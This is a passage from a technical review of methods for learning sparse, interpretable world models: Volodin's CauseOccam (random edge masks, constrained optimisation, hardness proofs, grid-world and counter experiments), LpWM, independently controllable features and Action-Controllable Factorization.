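These numbers encode the current position and the move, rather than the next position. Since each coordinate is 1 or 2, a value of 12 for x can only mean that x was 2 and the agent moved up. The reconstructor can work out the next position from this code and draw the correct image, so L_obs is zero. When both values are 1 or 2, it draws the agent at that position, so L_rec is zero as well. But the graph wrongly connects up and down to the horizontal coordinate, and left and right to the vertical one. The sparsity penalty is the same for this graph as for the true one, because both have six edges. L_feat does penalize it, since every vertical move puts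 the forecast of x about ten cells away from its true next value.

In the remaining example, the features are

f₁ = x and f₂ = αy + (1 − α)x,

where α is close to zero. Suppose the model predicts x perfectly and always guesses the average for y. If x and y are independent and have the same variance, the relative error of f₂ is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

For α = 0.01 this is about 0.0001, even though the model has learned nothing about how y changes. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because nearly all the variation in f₂ comes from x. The reconstructor can still compute y as (f₂ − (1 − α)f₁)/α, so L_rec is zero. The graph has six edges again, but none of them comes from the up and down moves. Only L_obs is large, because the predicted image shows the agent at the wrong height.

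### Training edges that are either on or off

The fourth loss counts edges. Gradient descent can't minimize it directly, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1 and gradient descent makes small adjustments to continuous quantities. Trying every mask is also impractical. With only two features and four moves, the masks have 24 entries, so there are about 17 million combinations, each needing its own trained model.

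Replacing the mask's zeros and ones with soft weights between 0 and 1 and adding an L1 penalty fails in a network with several layers. Soft weights rarely become exactly zero, and a later layer can multiply a weakened input by a large constant. For example, a weight of 0.001 followed by one of 1,000 restores the input in full, so the mask looks sparse even though the network still uses every input. The method was reasonable for the weighted sums in KeyChest, where a weight close to zero meant little influence.

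CauseOccam instead gives each edge a probability P_zj, where z is the predicted variable and j the input. During training, it switches edges on or off at random with these probabilities. The expected number of edges is the sum of the probabilities, which becomes the sparsity loss:

L_sparse = sum of P_zj over all possible edges.

This has the same form as an L1 penalty, but a later layer cannot undo it, because turning an edge off removes the input completely.

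Training then has to find out which probabilities to raise. Let p be the probability of one edge, and let L_on and L_off be the average prediction losses with that edge on and off. The expected loss is p L_on + (1 − p) L_off, so its slope with respect to p is

L_on − L_off.

CauseOccam estimates this difference from a batch of examples, each with its own random mask. It takes the average loss over the examples with the edge on and subtracts the average over those with it off. After each update, it clips the probabilities to between 0 and 1. Volodin calls the method a REINFORCE gradient, after a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the same reasoning to improve a policy from sampled actions. The estimate is correct on average and has no settings to tune, but it is noisy because the other edges switch on and off at the same time. In effect, the method repeats the Granger comparison throughout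 training, averaged over random choices of the other inputs.

The main alternative in the thesis is Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates the random switch with a smooth curve. The forward calculation still uses a true 0 or 1, but the gradient comes from

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−[log(p / (1 − p)) + g] / τ)),

where g is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. As τ approaches zero, s becomes a switch that equals 1 with probability p. Gumbel-Softmax can calculate a gradient from a single example, whereas the difference estimate needs at least one example with the edge on and one with it off. However, its gradient is biased, and Volodin shows that both the average size and the variance of the slope of s grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The noise pushes the probabilities away from the endpoints, so they never quite reach them.

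### Why probabilities must be able to reach 1

If edge probabilities could not reach 1, the features would be distorted as well as the graph. With a maximum probability of 0.99, an essential input would be missing from 1 per cent of the examples, and the model could only predict the average in those cases. The encoder could reduce the resulting error by copying the variable into a spare feature. Both copies would be missing only once in 10,000 examples, so the error would fall by a factor of 100. The learned description would then contain duplicates that correspond to nothing in the environment.

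Volodin illustrates this with two features, where every possible edge between them has probability p. If the features are copies of each other, each can be predicted from either one, and the total error is 2(1 − p)². If they are independent, each prediction needs one particular input, and the total error is 2(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the errors are 0.02 and 0.2, so training favours redundant features as long as edges are uncertain, regardless of the sparsity penalty. This was one reason for choosing the difference estimate, which lets a probability settle at exactly 1.

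CauseOccam keeps every edge's probability at or above 0.01. An edge with probability zero would never appear in a batch, so training could not detect that it would help and restore it. With a minimum of 0.01, even the least likely edge is on in about 50 examples of a 5,000-example batch, which Volodin found was enough to switch useful edges back on. A higher minimum would again encourage duplicates, because the model could collect information from many inputs that are each present some of the time.

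When training ends, CauseOccam has to remove the edges at the floor. If L_fit is the prediction loss with one edge at probability p, the loss without that edge is at most L_fit / (1 − p), so removing an edge at the floor raises the loss by about 1 per cent at most. Volodin gives this bound for a single edge. For 100 independent edges at the floor, the same reasoning only guarantees that the loss grows by no more than a factor of 2.7. CauseOccam decides which edges count as present by clustering the final probabilities into a low and a high group. Volodin notes that a cut-off of one half would work equally well at that point.

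### Inputs and features that keep changing

Random masks also make the predictor's task ambiguous. If the number of keys is zero, a masked key count looks exactly like a real one. The right response may differ, since the network should trust a real zero but turn to another, less reliable feature when the count is hidden. CauseOccam therefore gives each predictor its mask as an extra input:

predicted z = F_z([f, a] ⊙ B_z, B_z).

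Causal Dynamics Learning, from the previous section, avoids this ambiguity by marking a removed input with minus infinity. In CauseOccam, the extra input, the mask, also tells the network which combination of inputs it is receiving, which varies as the edge probabilities change throughout training. To train the networks on rare combinations, CauseOccam also uses masks drawn from a narrower range of probabilities, away from 0 and 1.

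The features also change during training, and each time the encoder moves to a new set of variables, the reconstructor no longer matches it and is slow to retrain. Volodin adds two linear layers, one just before the dynamics model and one just after it. These layers can mix, rotate or switch off features without affecting the reconstruction loss, because the direct path from the encoder to the reconstructor bypasses them.

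He also gives each feature its own encoder network and each pixel its own reconstructor network, reasoning that unrelated predictions gain nothing from shared layers. But all features share any convolutional layers in the encoder, which detect local patterns in an image.

### Fewest edges within a limit on error

The simplest way to combine the losses is a weighted sum, in which a coefficient λ sets the importance of sparsity. If sparsity counts for too much, the model drops edges it needs. If it counts for too little, nearly every edge stays. The right value depends on the environment, and nobody knows it in advance. Volodin prefers to state how much error is acceptable and ask for the fewest edges within that limit:

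minimise L_sparse, subject to L_rec ≤ c_rec, L_feat ≤ c_feat and L_obs ≤ c_obs.

The relative error makes these limits easier to choose, because 1 always corresponds to guessing the average.

CauseOccam solves this problem with Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights that determine how much each violated limit matters. The quantity to optimise is

L_sparse + λ_rec(L_rec − c_rec) + λ_feat(L_feat − c_feat) + λ_obs(L_obs − c_obs).

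The networks and edge probabilities take steps that reduce it, while the multipliers, which cannot be negative, take steps that increase it:

λ_i ← λ_i + η(L_i − c_i),

where η is the step size. If a loss is above its limit, its multiplier grows until accuracy outweighs sparsity, and edges switch on. Once the loss is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks and the model can remove edges again. Volodin therefore expects training to begin by adding most of the edges and then to remove the ones it can do without.

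The multipliers also determine how useful an edge has to be. Raising an edge's probability by a small amount increases L_sparse by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only if the edge's reduction in error, weighted by the multipliers, exceeds 1. With a single multiplier of 100, an edge has to lower the relative error by more than 0.01. The reduction is averaged over all the data, so an edge that matters only in rare situations is more likely to be left out, as it was with the L1 penalty in the example of the robot's table. Stricter error limits make the model less likely to omit such an edge, but more likely to include edges that help only by chance.

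Volodin also considered the reverse problem, in which the user sets the number of edges and training minimises the error. The updates would remove edges until they reached the target and only then improve the predictions. This requires a good guess at the size of the graph, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. Another option in the thesis raises the weight on sparsity by a fixed percentage whenever the combined error is acceptable and lowers it otherwise. It resembles the multiplier method, but the size of the adjustment does not depend on how far the error is from its limit.

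The alternating updates may not converge to the best solution, because neural networks have many local optima and each group of weights keeps changing the task for the others. The multipliers may also have to change by several orders of magnitude as edges disappear, so Volodin suggests writing λ as exp(μ) and updating μ, which makes large changes faster. He also found that training the dynamics model, the encoder and the reconstructor in turn, for several steps each, worked better than updating everything at once.

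### How hard the joint search is

Finding a sparse causal graph can be manageable when the variables are given. Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013) prove in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* that if no variable has more than k neighbours in the graph, an algorithm can find the causal model of N variables with at most about N^(2(k+2)) tests of statistical independence, which is polynomial in N for a fixed k. Volodin argues that learning the encoder as well makes the search NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems.

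His proof considers an environment in which everything is linear:

next o = M_o o + M_a a.

The encoder is an invertible matrix E, so f = E o, and its inverse serves as the reconstructor. The dynamics of the features are then

next f = (E M_o E⁻¹) f + (E M_a) a.

Each non-zero entry in these two matrices is an edge, so the task is to find the E that minimises

‖E M_o E⁻¹‖₀ + ‖E M_a‖₀.

Suppose M_o is zero, so the next observation depends only on the action. The remaining task is to choose an invertible E that makes E M_a as sparse as possible. This is a form of sparse dictionary learning, a signal-processing problem in which the learner receives a set of signals and looks for a small collection of building blocks, called the dictionary, such that each signal combines only a few of them. Here the signals are the columns of M_a, each the effect of one action, and the building blocks are the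 columns of E⁻¹.

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proves that dictionary learning is NP-hard even when the dictionary is a square matrix, the case Volodin needs. The proof starts from matrix sparsification, the problem of multiplying a given matrix by an invertible one to leave as few non-zero entries as possible. Gottlieb and Neylon (2010), in *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem*, credit McCormick with an earlier proof that this problem is hard. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, reach the same conclusion about dictionary learning by starting from a problem about dividing the nodes of a network into two groups.

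The argument also works for an environment with memory if M_o is the identity matrix, so that everything stays as it is unless an action changes it. Then E M_o E⁻¹ is the identity for every E and always contributes one edge per feature, so the only way to save edges is again to make E M_a sparse. The grid world has dynamics of this kind away from its walls.

The grid world is an easy case because left and right have opposite effects, as do up and down, so the columns of M_a point along only two lines. Using those lines as the axes gives one edge per move, four in total, while the features x + y and x − y need eight. More generally, Volodin notes that if some encoder ties each action to a single feature, a learner can find it in polynomial time by grouping actions with parallel effects. The search is also easy if all the actions have linearly independent effects, because each action can then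 have its own feature. It can be hard only when there are more actions than independent effects and no encoder ties each action to a single feature.

Accepting a nearly optimal graph does not necessarily help in those cases. Tillmann shows, under a somewhat stronger assumption than the usual one, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution whose number of non-zero entries is within a large factor of the minimum. That factor grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of the signals' length. This is a worst-case result, and a particular environment may be much easier.

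Volodin concludes that the non-linear problem is also NP-hard, because it includes the linear one. This does not necessarily follow, since a non-linear learner can describe a linear environment with a non-linear encoder, and that extra freedom may make the sparsest graph easier to find. For example, with an unrestricted encoder and a deterministic policy, the three-edge graph is available without any search. CauseOccam's networks fall between a linear encoder and an unrestricted one, so neither the linear proof nor the three-edge construction establishes how hard the search is for them.

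## What CauseOccam recovered, and why the sparsest graph may not be readable

Volodin reports four graphs that CauseOccam learned, all in environments small enough for a person to work out the correct graph by hand. CauseOccam received the true variables for the first graph but had to find both the variables and the edges for the other three. The running times are for one graphics processor.

| Environment | What the learner received | Running time | Reported outcome |
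|---|---|---|---|
| SparseMatrix, five variables | the variables themselves | about 3 minutes | the true graph |
| VectorIncrement, five counters | an image of five digits with its pixels shuffled | about 7.5 hours | a correct graph with fewer edges than expected |
| 5×5 grid world | the player's position on the grid | about 3 minutes | one feature for each coordinate |
| 5×5 grid world with health | the same, plus a health bar | about 6 hours | health as a further variable |

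The state of SparseMatrix is a list of five numbers. At every step, the environment multiplies the list by a fixed matrix with seven non-zero entries, each 1 or −1. It then adds the effect of the chosen action, but only to numbers that are positive after the multiplication, so the actions have a nonlinear effect. In the version that Volodin tested, the actions add seven links, which makes 14 real edges out of 50 possible edges between the inputs and the next state. CauseOccam found the correct edges, so its random masks and multipliers can select edges. The test does not involve the encoder, because the features were already correct.

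In the plain grid world, Volodin identifies one feature by its response to left and right, and the other by its response to up and down. This is good evidence that CauseOccam separated the axes, but weaker evidence that each feature is an ordinary coordinate. A feature that numbered the columns 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 would have the same edges, but a reader would need a lookup table to see how moving right changes it. Any preference for the ordered version must come from the networks, which fit smooth functions more easily than irregular ones.

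The health bar raised the running time from three minutes to six hours. Unless the player eats, health is a countdown that depends only on its own previous value.

### What the experiments leave open

The thesis contains a hand-drawn graph of the full KeyChest game, with its keys, chests, food and lamp, but no learned one. Its graphs for CartPole and Breakout are also predictions. For CartPole from images, Volodin expects eight edges: one from each of the four variables to itself, two from the velocities to the positions, and two from the action. These edges leave out the effect of gravity, which makes the pole's angular velocity depend on its angle, so a correct graph would need more than eight.

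The thesis also reports no study in which people used a learned graph to predict the environment or explain an action. The learned features have no names, and Volodin suggests using existing tools for analysing neural networks to find their meanings. He expects, but did not test, that naming them would take very little data. For instance, once a model has a velocity variable, two labelled examples, "cart going left" and "cart going right", might be enough to attach the words to it.

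He ran 140 trials on VectorIncrement with two counters, again from pixels, to find out which parts of the design matter. Results worsened on every measure he tracked when the predictors did not receive the mask as an input, or when training used the ordinary squared error instead of the relative one. Separate networks for each feature and each pixel generally helped, except in predicting the reward and the end of the episode. The extra linear layers around the dynamics model made the results worse here, although training on KeyChest was much slower without them. Starting all edge probabilities at 0 or at 1 gave similar results but took longer.

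All of these variants keep the sparsity penalty, so the trials do not show that sparsity produced the readable variables. Testing that would require training the same networks without the penalty and checking whether the coordinates or counters still appeared. The trials measure prediction error, reconstruction accuracy and the loss in accuracy from switching edges off, which show which techniques help the model fit its data. None of these measures compares the learned variables or edges with the true ones.

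Volodin reports that training mainly fails by not reaching the required accuracy or by getting stuck in a local optimum. He gives no success rate, but even in SparseMatrix, the learned graph sometimes had more edges than necessary when the learner had to undo a linear encoding of the five numbers. With only five variables, the cause is more likely a local optimum than the worst-case hardness of the search. He also tried replacing the reconstructor with a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell the real next observation from others, but it worked less well.

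There appears to be no published replication of CauseOccam and no direct successor, so the evidence for the method is still the four graphs. The project's public code page on GitHub, *Simple world models lead to good abstractions*, was last updated in March 2023. The repository index Ecosyste.ms lists no forks (copies by other developers) of the thesis's own repository in its entry *ms-thesis*.

### Five counters and a clock

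VectorIncrement produced the most informative result. Its state is five counters that start at zero, and each of the five actions increments one counter. The agent is rewarded for raising the lowest counter, and the episode ends after a certain number of steps. The learner sees the counters as digits in a 5 by 19 pixel image, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way that makes the digits unrecognisable to a person.

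Volodin expected a graph with 24 edges. Each counter depends on itself and on its own action, which gives ten edges. The end of the episode depends on all five counters, because the number of steps taken can be determined only from their sum. This adds five edges. The reward adds nine, because it depends on all five counters and on four of the actions. The fifth action needs no edge to the reward, since the agent takes exactly one action per step and the model can infer the fifth when the other four are absent. The thesis reports 24 edges "out of 120" possible, but its formula for the number of possible edges, 2n² + 4n for n counters, gives 70.

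CauseOccam found something else. Four actions each had a feature of their own, while the remaining action had none. In place of the fifth counter was a feature from which elapsed time can be computed with an R² of 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This feature alone determined when the episode ended. The thesis does not print the number of edges in the learned graph, but a model that predicts everything exactly would need these:

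| Edges into | Five counters | Four counters and time |
|---|---|---|
| the counters | 10 | 8 |
| time | – | 1 |
| the end of the episode | 5 | 1 |
| the reward | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 19 |

Predicting time requires only its previous value, which removes one edge from an action. The other four edges removed were used to predict the end of the episode. Predicting the reward still requires nine edges, because the model has to calculate the missing counter by subtracting the other four from the time. Keeping all five counters and adding time as a sixth feature would take 21 edges.

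This count does not fit a later remark in the thesis, where Volodin writes that time and the end of the episode have no connection to the rest of the graph. The reward would then have eight edges, making 18 in total, but the model could not infer the missing counter. If the four visible counters were all at 3 or more, the missing one might be at 2, and the model could not predict whether raising a counter from 3 would earn a reward. A graph with 18 edges would therefore mispredict some rewards, although the error might stay within the permitted limit.

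Whether a person would prefer the description with the clock depends on the question. It is clearly better for explaining when the episode ends. Volodin argues that people learn a concept of time for the same reason, since it helps them predict sunrise and whether the metro is open. But the description is worse for explaining what the third action does. That action raises a digit on the screen, but no feature represents the digit, and the action changes none of the remaining features. To explain a reward for this action, a reader would have to say that the time minus the other four counters was the lowest value.

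The encoder receives only the image, so it can compute "time" only as the sum of the five digits. This sum equals the elapsed time because the counters start at zero and every action adds exactly one. If an action sometimes failed, the sum would no longer match the elapsed time. A description by counters would then need a new rule only for the affected counter, while the other description would also need a new rule for "time".

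The penalty also does not determine which of the five counters time replaces, because replacing any of them gives a graph with 19 edges. That graph has five fewer edges than the one with all five counters, and four of the five are due to requiring the model to predict the end of the episode. Without that requirement, the graph with all five counters would need 19 edges and the graph with time would need 18.

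### One number for the whole state

Elapsed time is at least a concept that people have. An edge count can also favour features that mean nothing to anyone. In a two-by-two grid world, a single feature can number the cells, with 1 and 2 in the left column from bottom to top, and 3 and 4 in the right column. This table gives the next value:

| Current value | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
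| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The graph has five edges, while the graph for the two coordinates has six. Four would be enough, because the model can infer the fourth move when the other three are absent. The two coordinates cannot save an edge this way, because the model has to distinguish each coordinate's two moves from everything else. In VectorIncrement, one number that encoded all five counters would need only 11 edges: five for its own next value, five for the reward and one for the end of the episode.

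The shorter graph is less informative because it shows only that the next state depends on the current state and the move, which is true of every Markov environment. All the structure a reader might want, such as the independence of horizontal and vertical movement, is in the function that computes the next state, which the graph does not show.

Volodin replies that this problem disappears in large grids, because the networks have a fixed size. On an N-by-N grid, the single feature would be

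f = N(x − 1) + y.

To recover y from f, a network must compute the remainder after division by N. As f increases, this remainder rises to its maximum and drops back once per column. A network of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, can only produce a line with a limited number of bends. With enough columns, the remainder requires more bends than the network can produce, whereas the rule for a coordinate is equally simple on any grid.

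The argument is correct for a grid of unlimited size, but it is weaker for the grids anyone would use. If the observation has one pixel per cell, the encoder does not need remainders. It can multiply each pixel by the number of its cell and add up the results. The reconstructor does not need remainders either, because CauseOccam has a separate network for each pixel, which only has to respond when f is close to its own cell's number. The dynamics are almost as easy, since moving right adds N to f, moving left subtracts N, and moving up or down adds or subtracts 1.

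The only difficulty is at the walls, where an agent at the top of a column has to stay there when it tries to move up, instead of jumping to the bottom of the next column. A five-by-five grid has five such exceptions for moving up and five for moving down. A network needs about three bends to handle each one, or roughly 30 in total, and a layer with a hundred units can easily produce that many. Adding layers increases the number further. A layer that folds its input in half doubles the number of teeth in a sawtooth function, so ten such layers can produce about a thousand.

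A model can also ignore the top and bottom walls, which causes some errors. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any cell of an N-by-N grid and moves at random. It then pushes against one of these walls once every 2N steps on average, and on those steps the predicted image shows it in the wrong cell. The relative error of the image, averaged over its pixels, is about 1/N. This is 0.2 on a 5-by-5 grid, 0.1 on a 10-by-10 grid and 0.01 on a 100-by-100 grid. The shortcut is therefore more likely to stay within a fixed error limit as the grid grows, which is the opposite of what the reply predicts.

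Larger grids do require more precision from the reconstructor. On the largest of these grids, f has 10,000 different values, and the reconstructor must tell each from its neighbours, while a coordinate has only 100. Gradient descent is slow to learn such sharp distinctions, so large grids may favour coordinates after all, though more because of how networks learn than because of what they can represent.

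On the five-by-five grid, CauseOccam found two coordinates and six edges, although a graph with five edges or fewer exists. Unless its networks were too small to represent that graph, training stopped at a readable solution that was not the sparsest. According to the thesis abstract, the method can uncover the graph with the fewest edges, but here a better search might have produced a less readable model.

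Other learners face the same difficulty. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also places L1 penalties on graphs of hidden variables, and states that its guarantee of finding the true variables no longer holds when an encoder must extract them from pixels. A different measure of simplicity does not necessarily help. *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* describes a model that makes the effect of an action depend as little as possible on the current state, with dependence measured by mutual information. In the grid world, this measure is the same for the single number and the two coordinates, because each change in one description corresponds to exactly one change in the other.

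### One-hot codes as a counterexample

Requiring few active features does not guarantee readable variables any more than requiring few edges does. Volodin's counterexample is a one-hot code, which has one feature per cell. On a ten-by-ten grid, only one of its 100 features is active at a time, but the two coordinates are not explicit in the code.

He also considers codes with fewer features, in case the problem is the number of features and not their sparsity, but the coordinates do not appear in these codes either. With 14 features, there are 14 patterns with one active feature and 91 with two, enough for all 100 cells. But sparsity does not determine which cell gets which pattern, so neighbouring cells can have unrelated codes, and one step can change up to four features. With still fewer features, some cells need patterns with many active features, and the code is no longer sparse.

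The argument is sound about the dynamics, but interpretability also depends on what the features mean. Each feature of the one-hot code has a plain meaning, such as "the agent is in the third cell of the second row", and a person could label all 100 without difficulty. But the person could not easily read the rules for moving between cells, which amount to a table with 400 entries.

### LpWM: the same code as an ideal

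The one-hot code is also the starting point for Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, but they treat it as an ideal. They prove that if nearby states stay reasonably close after any given action, a one-hot code can make the dynamics linear. The encoder divides the state space into N cells, and each action a has its own matrix P(a), so that

next z = P(a) z.

Each column of P(a) contains a single 1, which moves the active feature from the current cell to the next. If every state lies within ε of the centre of its cell, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, the prediction error is at most (L + 1)ε.

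This does not contradict Volodin's proof about the three-cell corridor, because that proof allows only one matrix for all actions, while here each action has its own. However, the number of cells needed grows quickly with the dimension of the state. In d dimensions, the error with N cells shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

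Because exact one-hot codes are impractical, LpWM learns features, many of which are zero at any moment. It has an encoder and a predictor but no reconstructor. Training minimises the distance between the predicted and the actual next features, plus a term that keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features. This term compares the distribution of the features with a target distribution along many random directions. The target is a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with every negative value replaced by zero, so half of its values are exactly zero. The main comparison is with LeWM, a similar model whose target is a Gaussian and whose features are almost never zero. Neither model limits the number of edges, so every next feature may depend on all the current ones.

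To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted features end up closest to those of the goal. Kuang and colleagues varied the complexity of the predictor to see whether sparse features are easier to predict. In Wall, where a dot has to pass through a doorway, a simple linear predictor already succeeded almost every time with both kinds of features. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the results depended on the predictor:

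| Predictor in PushT | Advantage of sparse features in success rate |
|---|---|
| Linear, one frame | none; both fail |
| Linear, three frames | 11 to 23 points |
| Linear followed by one non-linear layer | 24 to 57 points |
| The same, with matrices that vary with the state | 36 to 45 points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | little or none |

Some of LpWM's advantage over LeWM may come from a difference in their predictors. LpWM's predictors end by setting negative values to zero, so even the "linear" ones are not quite linear, while LeWM's predictors don't have this step. LpWM outperformed another dense model, which uses a method called VICReg to keep its features from collapsing, even with the six-layer transformer.

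### Zones, contact and what the zeros mean

The more relevant test for interpretability is Piecewise, an open room with four or nine zones, each of which adds a constant drift in a different direction to the agent's movement. With four zones, random goals and replanning after each block of actions, LpWM reached the goal in 84.7 per cent of trials and LeWM in 65.3 per cent. With nine zones, the figures were 58.7 and 50.0 per cent.

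Kuang and colleagues then looked at the support, meaning the set of non-zero features. They measured the overlap between two supports as the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was high between positions in the same zone and dropped sharply at the boundaries, even when the image did not show the zones. A linear classifier identified the zone from the support with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy. The exact position was easier to read from the sizes of the features than from the support. The model had thus separated a discrete fact, which rule of motion applies, from continuous details such as position.

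This regularity is real and useful, but it does not provide a list of readable variables. The researchers knew the zones in advance and used them to train the classifier. Many features are also active at once, on average between 28 and 63 per cent of them in the planning experiments, which used larger models. That is about 100 non-zero numbers in the sparsest case and more than 2,000 in the largest models. No individual feature has to stand for a zone, and the support does not show which variables influence which.

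Volodin's claim that sparse features do not guarantee simple explanations is therefore compatible with LpWM's finding that they can reveal structure in some environments. The term "simple dynamics" also means different things in the two works. A one-hot code gives each action a linear rule but needs many edges, while coordinates need few edges but a non-linear rule at the walls.

Another experiment with LpWM supports the point that sparse features are not sufficient. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the support changed whenever the arm moved, rather than when the gripper touched the cube, as Kuang and colleagues had hoped. Changes in the support had a correlation of 0.87 with the arm's motion and 0.05 with contact. Kuang and colleagues then penalized changes in the support from one frame to the next. With the strongest penalty, the correlation with the arm's motion fell to 0.40,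 while the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and with the cube's motion from under 0.3 to 0.80. Planning was equally successful with and without the penalty, so the success rate could not be used to tell which events the support was tracking.

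## Variables defined by what each action changes

In the grid world, each move changes one coordinate and leaves the other alone. A learner can search for features with this property instead of penalising every edge as CauseOccam does. The constraint then applies only to edges that start at actions, and the features may depend on one another in any way. *Independently Controllable Features* (Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, 2017) presented an early version of this idea.

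### One policy for each feature

Bengio and colleagues call a property of the environment independently controllable if some policy changes it without changing the others. Their system trains an encoder and a reconstructor together with K policies, one for each of K features. The selectivity of feature k for an action is its share of the total change:

sel(k) = average of |next f_k − f_k| / (sum over all features j of |next f_j − f_j|).

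It equals 1 if the action changes feature k and nothing else. The expanded paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), minimises

reconstruction error − λ × (sum over k of the average selectivity of feature k under policy k).

Each policy's reward is selectivity, so it learns to choose actions that change its own feature. The encoder also adjusts to make the features easier to change separately. Reconstruction alone would not have this effect, because the reconstructor can undo any reversible mixing of features by the encoder.

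The totals for the grid world show which features the objective prefers. Here K is 2, and the agent is away from the walls.

| Features | Highest selectivity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| x + y and x − y | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| the cell's number and a constant | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Selectivity therefore rules out representing the whole state as a single number, which an edge count can favour. But this depends on K, the number of features the researcher chooses. If K is 1, the cell's number gets the highest possible score.

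### What selectivity found

In the first experiment, the agent moved a small square around a 12-by-12-pixel image. The features tracked the square's horizontal and vertical positions. An ordinary autoencoder, trained only to encode and reconstruct the image, reproduced the square correctly but didn't separate the two positions. The method still worked when the environment ignored or randomly replaced the chosen action half the time.

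The learner had four features for these two coordinates and used all of them, storing each coordinate twice with opposite signs. The objective used by Bengio and colleagues rewards this duplication. It sums log(1 + sel) over the features, where sel is a directed version of selectivity that counts only increases. The four duplicates score 4 log 1.5, or about 1.62, while x, y and two constants score 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The duplicates need 12 edges instead of six, so this objective can give a higher score to a graph with more edges than necessary.

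In another experiment, the image showed two handwritten digits, each with its own four moves. Without any reconstruction loss, training was slower, but for each of the four coordinates the learner found at least one feature that varied almost linearly with it. A test in MazeBase, a collection of small two-dimensional games, gave the agent a second copy of "up" and a diagonal move, "down and left". The learner treated both copies of "up" as the same change and did not create a separate direction for the diagonal move, which "down" and "left" already explained.

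A fixed list of features does not suit scenes in which objects come and go. Thomas, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, replace the list with vectors φ that a network generates for the current scene. Each φ describes an intended change in the features and has its own policy, which earns the reward

average of log [A(φ) / average of A(φ′) over other possible φ′].

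A(φ) measures how closely the actual change matches φ. The reward is high when an observer could tell from the change which φ the agent was following, and the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and the next features. The model could predict the features that resulted from three-step policies. However, Thomas and colleagues describe training as unstable, and the network often generated only some of the possible changes. They suggest that the requirement of strict separation may need to be relaxed.

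### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, pursue the same goal without training a policy for each feature. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), learns from a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. One action must be a no-op, which lets the environment run without interference.

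ACF assumes that the next values of the true variables are independent of one another given the current state and the action. It also assumes that a variable the action does not affect has the same probabilities as under the no-op. Finally, each image must determine the state, through a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse. Suppose action a affects only variable j in the current state. Then

p(next image | image, a) / p(next image | image, no-op) = p(next s_j | s, a) / p(next s_j | s, no-op).

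The terms for all the other variables cancel, as does the term for converting between images and variables. For example, suppose the agent is at x = 3. Waiting leaves it near 3 and moving right takes it to about 4, in both cases with normally distributed noise of variance σ². The logarithm of the ratio is

(next x − 3.5) / σ²,

which does not contain y.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so ACF learns a score E(next f_i, a, f) for each feature i, which is high if the next value is plausible after action a. It estimates the log ratio as

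log r_a = sum over i of [E(next f_i, a, f) − E(next f_i, no-op, f)].

The contrastive loss trains a classifier for every action except the no-op. Given a transition, the classifier has to decide whether action a produced it, and its estimated probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−log r_a − ζ_a)),

where ζ_a is the log of how often the data-collecting policy chose a relative to the no-op. A mistake changes both the scores and the encoder. ACF has no reconstructor. Instead, an inverse loss asks the model to identify the action from the features before and after it, and a forward loss asks it to pick the true next features out of a batch. A fourth loss estimates the data-collecting policy. Every score may use all the current features, so ACF places no limit on the edges between features.

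### What the theorem assumes and the training omits

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each learned feature is a smooth, reversible function of one true variable if the agent can affect every variable, the scores are accurate, and the state space is connected, with no gaps between its parts. The learned score difference for each action must also depend on only one feature. If the true and learned log ratios each depend on a single variable, the mapping between the true variables and the learned features must pair those two. Connectedness keeps the pairing the same in every state.

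The condition that the difference depends on one feature is essential, and none of the four losses imposes it. With u = x + y and v = x − y as features, the log ratio in the example becomes

(next u + next v − 7) / 2σ².

This is a sum of one term per feature, which is the form that ACF's scores can represent, so a classifier that uses u and v can be as accurate as one that uses x and y. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the classifiers encourage sparsity by competing to capture what is distinctive about each action.

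Training also differs from the proof in that each classifier's negative examples come from all the other actions, whereas the proof compares each action with the no-op. Distinguishing "right" from a mixture that includes "up" and "down" requires y as well as x, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

### Scores on environments with known variables

The tests used four environments, with 32-by-32-pixel images and 150,000 transitions from each. In Grid2D, the agent has four moves on a continuous plane. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger. In FourRooms, it can turn as well as move, and in DoorKey it needs a key to open a door. The researchers chose the number of features, from two in Grid2D to seven in DoorKey. The theorem's connectedness condition requires a continuous environment, because separate grid cells are not connected, and only Grid2D is described as continuous.

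To score a method, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each true variable from each single feature, and measured the fit by R². They then matched features to variables one to one to maximize the average R², which is the matching score. A second score measures leakage by averaging each feature's highest R² for any variable other than its match. Ideally leakage would be 0, but related variables such as the positions of a taxi and its passenger make this impossible.

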